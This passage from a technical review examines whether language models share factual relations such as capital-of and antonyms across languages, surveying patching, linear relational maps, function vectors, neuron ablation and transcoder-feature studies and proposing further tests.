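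The choice of a language other than English comes later and is harder to move. In Gemma, vectors from prompts for English output switched 68% to 94% of outputs. A vector from a prompt for Chinese output switched at most 44% of outputs that should have been in Khmer, and one from a prompt for Russian output switched at most 8% of those that should have been in Ukrainian.

If XGLM and EuroLLM have a similar default, the output language may arrive before the object only because the source prompt is English. With a Korean source prompt, the object might come first, and the same-relation test would then give the Korean prompt's answer in the target language, a result that was rare with English sources. Some evidence from translation counts against this, since "limone" showed Italian arriving before the concept in Llama 2. But Italian uses Latin script and has plenty of training text, and Qian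 and Scherrer found that such languages behave more like English.

A later language stage would not weaken the finding that a request can be moved without its language, and would leave more layers at which to move it. A more serious gap is that the experiments only moved requests from English into seven other languages, so they do not show whether a request read in Korean works equally well in an English or Arabic prompt. Running the same-subject test from every language into every other would show this without a new method.

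### What the copied vector contains

A successful patch moves the request for a capital, but not necessarily the operation that finds it. The later layers still have to retrieve the city for "Francia". Fierro and colleagues compare the copied vector to a task vector, which specifies what the model should extract and in which language. Such instructions can be quite general. For example, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* that an instruction to translate from English into one language also helped with translation into others.

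Suppose a model had two capital-of operations, one triggered by English requests and one by Spanish requests, and both accepted "Francia" as input. An English request patched into a Spanish prompt would trigger the English operation, and the model would output "París" as long as the Spanish output stage could express the result. The patch would succeed even though ordinary Spanish prompts never used that operation. So the same-subject test shows that one operation can serve both languages, but not that it normally does. Patching in the other direction would not settle this, because the Spanish operation might also accept "France". Researchers would have to find the parts of the model that carry out the operation after an English request and check whether switching them off also impairs ordinary Spanish recall.

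Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between separately trained models. After a rotation, English vectors worked in a German model that shared no weights with the English one, and the non-English models' training text was at most 0.1% English. Successful transfer therefore does not require a shared network. Transfer within one multilingual model needs no rotation, which makes separate operations less plausible but still possible.

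The copied vector might also encode only part of the relation, such as that the answer is a city. With "Francia" as the subject, that would often be enough to produce "París", since the capital is the city most closely associated with France. The rates pool many relations, so they do not show how often this happens. A stricter test would use two relations with the same type of answer. For example, the vector could be copied from "Karl Marx was born in" into "Karl Marx murió en" (Karl Marx died in). The answer should change to "Tréveris" (Trier) if the vector encodes the birthplace relation, but stay "Londres" if it encodes only that the answer is a city.

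*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) examined vectors that carry a task from a series of examples to a new prompt. These vectors worked mainly at particular tokens, such as the colon before an answer. When a task combined independent parts, a single vector carried only some of them. A request such as "the capital of the country where this person was born" combines two relations, so success with single relations may not extend to it.

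None of the three tests changes the language, the relation and the subject at once. A useful further test would do this, for instance by patching the vector from "The capital of Poland is" into "El idioma oficial de Suecia es". If the model answered "Estocolmo", the relation would have come from the English prompt, and the subject and output language from the Spanish one. The vector could not have supplied the answer itself, because the English prompt is about another country. Ruling that out currently requires combining two tests that use different pairs of facts.

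Finally, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model completed each prompt correctly in that prompt's own language. Lu and colleagues found that many multilingual errors occur because a prompt does not sufficiently engage the recall mechanism that works well in English, or because the model finds the answer and then translates it wrongly. The filter removes target prompts with either kind of error, so EuroLLM's 71.4% for Korean does not measure how often an ordinary Korean prompt engages the mechanism that English prompts use. The same patch could help researchers find out. If a Korean prompt about a capital fails, inserting the request from an English prompt about another country's capital should correct the answer if the Korean wording was at fault, but not if the model cannot retrieve the fact from the country's Korean name.

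## Fitting a relation's map or vector in one language and using it in another

Patching a request for a capital into a Spanish prompt transfers the instruction, but the model's later layers still have to find the city. To compare how a model does this in each language, a researcher needs a description of the step that can be applied outside the model. For some relations, a linear relational map provides one, because its matrix and offset turn the vector for "Poland" into a vector that the output step decodes to "Warsaw". The researcher can fit the map in English and then apply it to the vector for the Spanish "Polonia".

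### Fitting and scoring a linear relational map

Let F be everything the model does between the subject's vector s in a middle layer and the final vector at the last token. F is not linear, but close to any one subject s₁ a linear approximation works:

F(s) ≈ F(s₁) + J₁ (s − s₁)

J₁ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues build a map for a whole relation from several such approximations:

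1. Choose eight examples, such as eight countries. Put the other seven, with their capitals, before each one, so that the model is likely to answer with a capital.
2. Run the model on each prompt and calculate the Jacobian Jᵢ from the model's own derivatives.
3. Average over the examples: W = mean of Jᵢ, and b = mean of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢ sᵢ].
4. Multiply W by a factor β, which gives the map R(s) = βWs + b.
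5. Apply the model's output step to R(s) and take the top token.

The factor β is necessary because the model rescales vectors to a standard length, which makes W underestimate how much the output depends on the subject. For GPT-J, the researchers used β = 2.25. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, use a slightly different offset, which makes the role of β easier to see:

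R(s) = mean of [F(sᵢ) + β Jᵢ (s − sᵢ)]

The first term, the average answer vector of the examples, is the same for every country. If β is too small, this term dominates and the map gives nearly the same answer for every subject.

One of the two scores Hernandez and colleagues give a map is faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own answer. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for countries' capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the layer and β on the same subjects they scored. Some relations have no usable map. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of its answers.

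A faithful map might still rely on a correlation that the model itself ignores. Causality tests this by running the map backwards. To make the model answer "Stockholm" when the prompt is about Poland, the researcher calculates

Δs = W⁺ (o_Stockholm − o_Warsaw)

where W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W. The edit counts as a success if adding Δs to Poland's vector makes "Stockholm" the top answer. When Hernandez and colleagues chose each map's settings for the best causality, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 across relations.

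### The test across languages

To test the map across languages, the researcher fits it on English prompts and applies it to the vector at the last token of "Polonia" in a Spanish prompt. Because the map's output is at the last layer, it will produce English words, so the simplest way to score it is to accept either "Warsaw" or "Varsovia". Alternatively, the researcher can read the object from an earlier layer or estimate a new offset from a few Spanish examples.

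A score for the English map means little without comparisons on the same Spanish subjects:

| What the researcher applies | What the score shows |
|---|---|
| Capital map fitted on Spanish | How well any linear map can do in Spanish |
| English map for another relation | Whether the map has to be the one for capitals |
| The average English answer alone | How far one gets without using the country |

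The control relation needs to be chosen carefully. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each of 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several reached a faithfulness above 0.7 on another one. The researchers concluded that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country something belongs to, rather than represent distinct relations. A map fitted to capitals in English could therefore succeed in Spanish merely because it extracts an important city. A map for largest cities is a better control than one for official languages, which is too easy because it does not produce cities, provided the test includes countries such as Turkey, where the capital and the largest city differ.

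The third comparison matters most when many subjects share an answer. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) left out a relation between landmarks and continents in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The comparison matters less for capitals, because a constant answer can be right for only one country.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that every vector has two numbers and that the output step picks the nearest of three cities: Warsaw at (1, 3), Stockholm at (4, 1) and Yerevan at (−2, −1). The English capital map is

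R(x, y) = (1 + 3y, 1 + 2x)

The English vectors are (1, 0) for Poland, (0, 1) for Sweden and (−1, −1) for Armenia, and the map takes them exactly to their capitals. The average answer is (1, 1). Each Spanish vector equals the English one plus (0.5, 0). The control map, which takes (x, y) to (1 + 3x, 1 + 2y), is for another relation between countries and cities.

| Spanish subject | Vector | English capital map | Map for the other relation | Average answer alone |
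|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polonia | (1.5, 0) | (1, 4): Warsaw | (5.5, 1): Stockholm | (1, 1): Warsaw |
| Suecia | (0.5, 1) | (4, 2): Stockholm | (2.5, 3): Warsaw | (1, 1): Warsaw |
| Armenia | (−0.5, −1) | (−2, 0): Yerevan | (−0.5, −1): Yerevan | (1, 1): Warsaw |

The English capital map gets all three right, while each control gets one. The English map's output misses each city's exact position by the same amount, (0, 1), so changing the offset would remove the error.

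Now suppose the vector for "Suecia" were (1, 0.2). The map would give (1.6, 3), which is closest to Warsaw, and no single correction would fix both this result and the one for Polonia. The failure would come from where the model puts "Suecia", so it would not prove that Spanish has its own operator. A researcher who finds such a failure should also check how well the subject vectors of the two languages match.

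A causal version of the test avoids the problem of the output language. The researcher calculates Δs entirely from English prompts, adds it to the vector for "Polonia" in "La capital de Polonia es", and lets the model finish. If the model answers "Estocolmo", a direction that controls the capital in English also controls it in Spanish. But the edit might have changed the country from Poland to Sweden, not just the capital. To check, the researcher can add the same Δs to a Spanish prompt about Poland's currency. If the edit affects only the capital, the model should still answer with the złoty.

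As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a factual relation's map in one language and applied it in another. This is the most needed test of whether relations are shared across languages, because it is the only one described so far that compares the maps themselves. Existing studies address related questions.

### What researchers have measured instead

Linear maps can also approximate relations in languages other than English. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, studied how Llama-7B forms plurals. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the full map, a matrix plus an offset, reproduced 68% of the model's answers, and the matrix alone reproduced 56%. For the relation between things and their colours, the full map reached 70% but the matrix alone only 19%. Adding only the offset to the subject's vector reached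 45%, so much of what the colour map does is the same for every subject.

Xia and Kalita wrote separate prompts for each language and appear to have fitted each map within its own language. Their results therefore show that plural formation has a similar form in the four languages, in that a matrix can approximate it in each, but the four matrices could still be unrelated. Xia and Kalita also did not test causality.

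The patching experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to a transfer, although it concerns the subject's vector rather than the relation's map. They fitted a rotation between monolingual models on vectors from the ends of news sentences, then applied it unchanged to the vector of a word in the middle of a factual prompt. The same rotation worked for several relations. If the difference between languages depended on the relation, one rotation should not have been enough. This makes it more plausible that, within a multilingual model, a map fitted in one language could accept subjects from another, but it does not show whether the map's matrix would be the same in both languages.

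Other work suggests that transfer is likely to fail for relations whose subjects and objects rarely appear together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subject and object of each fact appear together, and found that a relation's average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality of its map. Maps had an average causality above 0.9 once the count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. A model can recall a relation's facts well even when the map is poor. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the map's causality was 0.44. These stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average.

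A low-resource language has fewer sentences that mention a country with its capital, so a map fitted in that language should be weaker. An English map could therefore beat a Swahili map on Swahili subjects just because the Swahili map is poor, which complicates the comparison. The effect of frequency could also help distinguish shared operators from separate ones. If each language has its own operator, a map's quality should depend on how often countries and capitals appear together in that language, whereas if the operator is shared, frequent mentions in English should also improve the Swahili map. Merullo and colleagues also found that examples the model gets wrong work as well for fitting as those it gets right, so researchers could use the same eight countries in every language.

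The subject's vector may matter more than the relation. Rohweder and colleagues used the prompt "{} is known for", which names no relation, to calculate what a model is ready to produce about a country or person. Relations for which this ranked the model's eventual answer higher tended to have more faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. If the model adds less information to "Polonia" than to "Poland", the English map could do worse on the Spanish word even though both languages use the same operator. Running the prompt in Spanish would detect this.

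Results also depend on how the relation is phrased and how the map is fitted. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 which language a sentence was in, with the question written in English, Italian, Spanish and Chinese. For each version, they trained a linear probe to predict the model's answer from the sentence alone. The Italian and Spanish versions lowered the probe's score by an average of 12.5 points in Gemma 2, while only the Italian version lowered it in Llama 3.1, by 6.7 points. They also found that maps built from Jacobians missed linear relations that the trained probe detected, and depended heavily on the choice of β. If an English map fails on Spanish subjects, researchers should therefore repeat the test with a trained map before concluding that the languages differ.

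### Mixing two languages' versions of a fact

Schut and colleagues did not fit a map, but their mixtures of two languages' vectors bear on whether the same later layers can process both. They used prompts about capitals in English, German, Dutch and French:

h = α h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) h(capital of Canada)

With mixtures of German and English, Llama-3.1-70B was more likely to answer in English.

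The linear maps for capitals help explain why the steady accuracy of these mixtures is weak evidence for a shared representation. If the remaining layers are roughly linear, each token's score for the mixture is the weighted average of its scores for the two original vectors. If "Ottawa" scores highest for both vectors, it must also score highest for every mixture of them.

A stricter test would combine three vectors:

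h(Canada, Dutch) − h(France, Dutch) + h(France, English)

Under the additive model, the French parts and the Dutch parts cancel, which leaves the vector for Canada in English. If the language model represented countries in unrelated ways in the two languages, nothing would cancel and it should not reliably answer "Ottawa".

### Function vectors

A linear relational map approximates the operation that finds the object. A function vector makes the model carry out its own operation. Laiyk and colleagues use the standard method of constructing one:

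1. Write prompts that contain several examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new word.
2. Make corrupted copies in which the answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. For each attention head, average its output over the intact prompts. Insert this average into the corrupted prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
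4. Add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effect. The sum is the function vector v.
5. Add v to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, in a middle layer, and see whether the model now performs the task.

Laiyk and colleagues built vectors for translating English into French, German and Spanish in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They tested each vector on 120 other English words and ten target languages. The correct translation moved up the ranking of possible next tokens for all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For the word "password" in Llama 3.2, the vector raised the probability of the Spanish "contraseña" by 21 percentage points and that of the Chinese 密码 by half a point.

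As a control, the researchers removed the vector's direction from the residual stream. Translations got worse in several languages, while scores on general benchmarks changed by at most one or two points. Six to eight of the ten most important attention heads were the same for all the translation directions compared. A rise in rank need not produce a correct translation, since a word that moves from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement even though the model would still never output it.

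All the input words were English, so the experiment shows that a vector works for other output languages, not that it works when the prompt is in another language. In *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did vary the prompt language. They built vectors from examples in which a model labels sentences with emotions, then added them to prompts in five languages that contained no examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, which combine precision and recall for each emotion and average the results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

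| Language of the vector | English test | German test | Chinese test | Spanish test | Russian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 41.4 | 52.5 |
| English | 53.7 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 62.4 | 72.1 |
| Chinese | 51.5 | 41.3 | 43.5 | 60.5 | 71.2 |
| Same as the test | 53.7 | 41.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 | 74.5 |

Vectors from another language worked almost as well as vectors from the test language, and in German and Chinese the English vector worked slightly better. Xue and colleagues also added irrelevant labels to the prompt, such as colours and nationalities. The score on Chinese then fell to 0 without a vector but was 42.7 with a vector from Russian examples. The benefit was less consistent when the prompt already contained examples, with a vector raising the score in 21 of 25 combinations of languages and lowering it in four.

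Transfer is easier for emotion labelling than for capital-of because the possible answers are the same six labels in every language, while capitals have no such short list. A vector that made the model choose from those labels and ignore the colours would improve the scores in every language, even if it didn't help the model recognise emotions.

Neither experiment rules out that part of the gain could come from any disturbance to the model. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on vectors that represent a language, reports that the right language's vector raised the average score by 4.9 points, while random vectors of the same length raised it by 1.4. Tests of function vectors should include the same random-vector control.

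### Does the vector represent the relation?

Xue and colleagues found that function vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B, and took this as a sign of a shared representation of the task. But function vectors can also be similar because the prompts have the same format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. A high similarity between languages is therefore informative only when compared with the similarity between different tasks in the same format.

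The vectors can also encode the output language. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with translations from English into French and ended with the word "salty". A function vector built from English antonyms raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector built from French antonyms raised the probabilities of "su" and "dou", the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", by 31 and 27 points.

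The French vector did lead to antonyms of "salty", so this result does not show that English and French have separate antonym relations. It shows that the vector also carried a preference for another language. Vectors built from Spanish examples favoured French answers almost as strongly, so the preference was not specific to French. The prompt also contained French translations, which made French answers more likely from the start.

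The researchers looked for a purer representation of the relation by finding heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format or language. They added up these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. Concept vectors from English, French and multiple-choice prompts all favoured "sweet", by 49, 54 and 35 points. At most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also in the top 20 for function vectors. But concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggested but not introduce one. A model can therefore represent a relation in the same way across languages and still rely mainly on other components to apply it.

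The researcher adds the same function vector whether the prompt is about Poland or Sweden, so the vector cannot contain the country's capital, and later layers have to compute it. The vector would therefore not be the relation operator even if it transferred perfectly between languages. As with last-token patching, successful transfer would not show that both languages normally use the same operation.

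A single vector also cannot replace every set of examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares a model's accuracy when given full examples with its accuracy when one vector replaces them. For capitalizing lower-case letters, accuracy was 1.00 with the examples and 0.91 with the vector. When the examples ran in both directions, so that the model had to switch the case of whichever letter it received, accuracy was still 1.00 with the examples but only 0.55 with the vector. A vector for "capital of" might therefore transfer well while one for a task that mixes "capital of" with "country of this capital" does not.

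A researcher could test whether a function vector for capital-of transfers between languages by building it from Spanish pairs such as "Polonia: Varsovia" and adding it to the bare English prompt "Sweden:". Its effect could be compared with those of an English vector for capitals, a Spanish vector for official languages and a random vector of the same length. The correct city and the language of the answer should be scored separately, because "Stockholm" would mean that the vector had transferred only the relation, and "Estocolmo" would mean that it had also transferred Spanish as the output language.

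## Finding the neurons and features that carry a relation and switching them off

To learn which parts of the model it uses for each language on ordinary prompts, researchers find the parts that are active for a relation in one language, switch them off, and check whether the model can still recall facts of that kind in another. Successful transfer of a request or a function vector does not show which parts these are.

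These parts can be attention heads or neurons, which are the individual numbers that a feedforward layer computes on the way to its update. With neurons, the test for capital-of runs as follows:

1. Run the model on English prompts about capitals and about other relations, and record the output of every neuron.
2. Rank the neurons by how well their output separates the prompts about capitals from the rest.
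3. Set the outputs of the top-ranked neurons to zero and ask in English about new countries.
4. Keep the same neurons switched off and ask the same questions in Spanish.
5. Repeat the test with questions about another relation, and with an equal number of neurons chosen at random.

The last step matters because almost any damage to a model can lower its scores. Only the first of these patterns points to a shared relation:

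| Capitals in English | Capitals in Spanish | Official languages in Spanish | What the neurons probably serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Capital-of in both languages |
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | Capital-of in English, or just the English wording |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | Something more general, such as answering questions |

### Neurons found with English prompts

Liu, Chen and colleagues ran this test on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025). They used 12 relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues, including a company's headquarters, a person's father and a star's constellation, but not capital-of.

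For each relation, they combined the prompts that the model answered correctly with four times as many prompts about other relations. They then ranked the prompts by each neuron's average output over the prompt's tokens. The neuron's score was its average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranking, recording at each prompt about the relation the share of prompts so far that are about it, and averaging these shares. A neuron scores 1 if all the relation's prompts rank first. If its output is unrelated to the relation, it scores about 0.2, because a fifth of the prompts are about that relation.

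The researchers kept the 3,000 best neurons for each relation, fewer than 0.4% of the feedforward neurons in the smaller model. Most of them were in the middle layers. They then tested the model on 50 new facts per relation. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference, but switching off a relation's own neurons clearly lowered accuracy for most relations.

The number of neurons that must be switched off before accuracy drops depends on the relation. In the smaller model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, with a similar drop for musicians' instruments. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons off. Other relations stayed largely intact until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were off. The neurons for company headquarters were an exception. Switching off 50,000 of them brought accuracy on every relation close to zero,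 so the set must have included neurons with a much more general function.

Even at 3,000, some relations affected each other:

| Neurons switched off | Relation tested | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | Athlete's position | Much worse | Much worse |
| Star's constellation | Landmark's continent | Worse | Worse |
| Company's chief executive | Company's headquarters | Slightly better | Slightly better |
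| Landmark's country | Landmark's continent | Better | Worse |

The first effect does not occur in reverse, probably because the model needs to know the sport to work out the position. The improvements suggest that neurons for one relation can interfere with another relation.

Some of the sets also overlap. Two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11 neurons in the smaller model, but the sets for occupation and sports position share 297, and those for father and mother share 2,053. The father and mother prompts are largely about the same people, so part of that overlap may come from the subjects rather than the relations. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to types of subject, such as companies. Some of the company neurons were also in the sets for relations that involve companies, but most neurons belonged to only one kind of set.

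### The same neurons in five other languages

To test whether these neurons also matter outside English, Liu and colleagues translated the 50 test facts for each relation into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. They then switched off the same neurons, which they had identified using only English prompts. Accuracy fell in nearly all the languages for most relations, in both models.

This result helps with a weakness of the English test. Each relation had only one or two English sentence patterns, and the new facts reused them, so a neuron that merely responds to the English word "constellation" would have scored well. Such a neuron should matter much less for the German prompt, which uses "Sternbild". The French prompt is less informative because French also uses "constellation".

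The evidence is weakest for Chinese and Japanese. The researchers reworded the German, Spanish and French prompts until the model reached at least 30% accuracy, but for some relations in Chinese and Japanese, no wording they tried reached this level. If a model starts with five of 50 facts right, losing three looks like a large drop but could easily be chance.

The prompts also differ in how much help they give. In the Chinese and Japanese examples for constellations, the star's name contains the full name of the constellation, so the model could copy the answer. The Spanish and French prompts about athletes list football and basketball as examples of sports, but the English prompt does not.

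In the larger model, however, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country reduced English accuracy to zero while leaving German accuracy intact. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model handles some relations in a language-specific way. The wording of the prompts could also explain this difference. The English prompt reads "Namba Station is in the country of? Answer:", while the German one asks which country the station is in and then begins the reply with "Es liegt in" (it is in). Testing an English prompt with the German structure would show whether the language or the wording is responsible.

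The comparison across languages also lacks two of the procedure's controls. It includes accuracy before and after the researchers switched off a relation's own neurons, but no results for random neurons in German or for other German relations. General damage is unlikely to explain the drop in German, since switching off random neurons had little effect in English, but German recall may be more fragile. In English, the facts the model still recalled tended to appear more often in a large public collection of text than the facts it lost. If facts that are rare in German text are also lost more easily, accuracy could drop a lot in German even if German doesn't depend more on these neurons.

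### From neurons to features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off can disturb more than one process. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore worked with learned features. A feature is an artificial neuron in a separate network trained to keep only a few features active at once. It often corresponds to something recognisable, such as smallness or French text.

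The separate network is a cross-layer transcoder. It reads the residual stream h before each feedforward layer and turns it into feature activations z, from which it reconstructs the feedforward updates of that layer and all later ones:

z(i) = ReLU( E(i) h(i) + a(i) )

update at layer j ≈ Σ D(i→j) z(i) + d(j), summed over all layers i up to j

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, E and D are learned matrices, and a and d are learned offsets. For one prompt, the researchers replace the feedforward layers with the transcoder, add an error term for whatever it fails to reconstruct, and keep the original attention patterns fixed. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, which gives an attribution graph. After removing weak connections, they group features with related meanings by hand.

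The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the features' activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Swapping parts of "the opposite of small"

Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found similar graphs for all three. Features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while other features represented the language and determined whether the answer was "large", "grand" or 大.

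Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Removing weak connections left only ten in all three graphs. A feature can be active in French without contributing much to the French answer, so counting active features overstates how much of the computation that produces the answers is shared across languages.

The researchers then replaced one group of features at a time. For the first two swaps, the new features came from English prompts:

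| Replacement | Where in the model | Answer in each language |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym features for antonym features | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Heat features of "hot" for size features of "small" | Early layers, at the word itself | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language's features for another's | First few layers, last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

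The first swap is the most relevant to relations. Like the patching experiments of Fierro and colleagues, it moves a request from English into another language, but it replaces only the features for the operation and leaves the rest of the last token's vector unchanged. Because the researchers also suppress the antonym features that the French and Chinese prompts had activated, the result gives some evidence about what the model ordinarily uses to process those prompts.

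However, the researchers had to raise the synonym features to about four times their normal activity before the answer changed, and they used six times the normal level. As with the averaged concept vectors, such an unusual state might produce the right answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use on normal text. The threshold was similar in all three languages, though, as one would expect if the features act on the same mechanism.

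The multilingual features for largeness still had stronger direct connections to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depended more on language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output of a multilingual representation. Qian and Scherrer found a similar default in translation.

### Can languages share a relation that has no neuron of its own?

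In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons in place of learned features. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold in nine languages, including Russian, Hindi and Arabic. For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the scores of the five most probable next tokens, and kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total.

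They then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the language, the word or the quality it describes. The measure was the probability that a neuron contributes more to a random prompt with the property than to one without it, so values near 1 or 0 indicate a specialist:

| Property | Specialised neurons | Location | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Hundreds | All layers, with a peak at the end | A neuron for Chinese output in layer 31 |
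| Word | Tens | Early and middle layers | A neuron for "hot" in layer 16 |
| Quality | Tens | Middle layers | A neuron for temperature in layer 14 |

Across all nine languages, the neuron for "hot" contributed an average of 1.66% when the question was about "hot" and nothing otherwise. Arora and colleagues therefore confirmed that individual neurons can represent a concept regardless of language, but they found no neuron for the antonym relation itself.

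The same researchers did find a neuron of this kind for capitals. They asked 50 English questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A neuron in layer 23, which usually responds to "is" in sentences about state capitals, contributed to every answer. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", by scaling the neuron's activity between zero and twice its normal value.

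The failure to find an antonym neuron does not show that languages have separate antonym relations. Suppose 40 neurons each contribute 0.3% of the score. None would pass the 0.5% threshold, but together they would account for 12%. If the same 40 neurons did this in both English and Hindi, the two languages would share the relation in the strict sense of using the same parts of the network, even though no single neuron represented it.

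The method could also have missed an antonym neuron. Lindsey and colleagues found that antonym features seem to work mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Like them, Arora and colleagues treat the attention pattern as fixed when they calculate contributions, so their calculation leaves out any effect a neuron has on that pattern. Every prompt in the set also asks for an opposite, so the method can't identify an antonym neuron by comparing antonyms with other relations.

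Some neurons may contribute to the relation for only some words. One neuron in layer 19, whose automatically generated description mentions duality and contrast, contributed nothing for "big" and "small". For the words about speed, it contributed −0.66% on average, lowering the scores of the likely answers. Such descriptions are often unreliable, but a relation could well consist of many small parts like this neuron.

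The results for Llama 2 also suggest that a relation is spread across many neurons. Across the 12 relations, Liu and colleagues found 103 prompts that the smaller model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but wrongly with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the other 2,000 neurons, the model failed on just 25 of these prompts. It failed on the remaining 78 only when both groups were off.

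Because of this redundancy, recall in German could still work after a set of English neurons is switched off, even if both languages use one larger set. Hochman and colleagues also found redundancy among layers.

Identifying the neurons separately in each language would help. If far more than 11 of the 3,000 best German neurons for a relation were also among the English ones, researchers could switch off the shared neurons, then the language-specific ones. If the two languages share a representation of the relation that is distributed over many neurons, the model would fail at the relation in both languages without the shared neurons, but still handle it in both without the language-specific ones.

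Even a neuron shared across languages might carry out only part of a relation. The neuron in layer 23, for example, might promote capitals in general, like the relation heads in *Summing Up the Facts*, while other parts of the model select the right one. In that case, the neuron would still have a large effect on the answer.

### How many features do languages share?

One pair of opposites is a narrow basis, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared features on paragraphs about many topics, with translations into French and Chinese. For each layer, they counted the features that were active anywhere in a paragraph and calculated

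overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If a paragraph and its translation each activate 100 features and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. The overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends of the model.

The proportion of features shared between languages was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that the proportion in Haiku is more than twice that in the smaller model. Because only two models were compared, it is unclear how much of this gap comes from size and how much from other differences between them.

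Measured overlap also rises as text samples get longer, according to preliminary results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Accidental activations might accumulate, or the model might represent the meaning more fully with more context. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared single sentences from English and French paragraphs. Matching last sentences overlapped more than matching first sentences, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. This supports the second explanation, because accidental activations should not become more specific to the meaning. It also suggests that short recall prompts may show less sharing than whole paragraphs do.

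Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, could vary the training data, because they trained their own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, and one further model saw no English at all. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its activations that fell in each language, and from these a multilingual score:

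score = − Σ p log p / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in only two languages scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. In the models with 12 layers, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. Every mixture showed this pattern, including the one without English, where the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. The models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

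So a model does not need English, or any dominant language, to develop features that respond to several languages. The dominant language still had some influence, since the overlap between English features and those of the other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English grew. But the other languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%.

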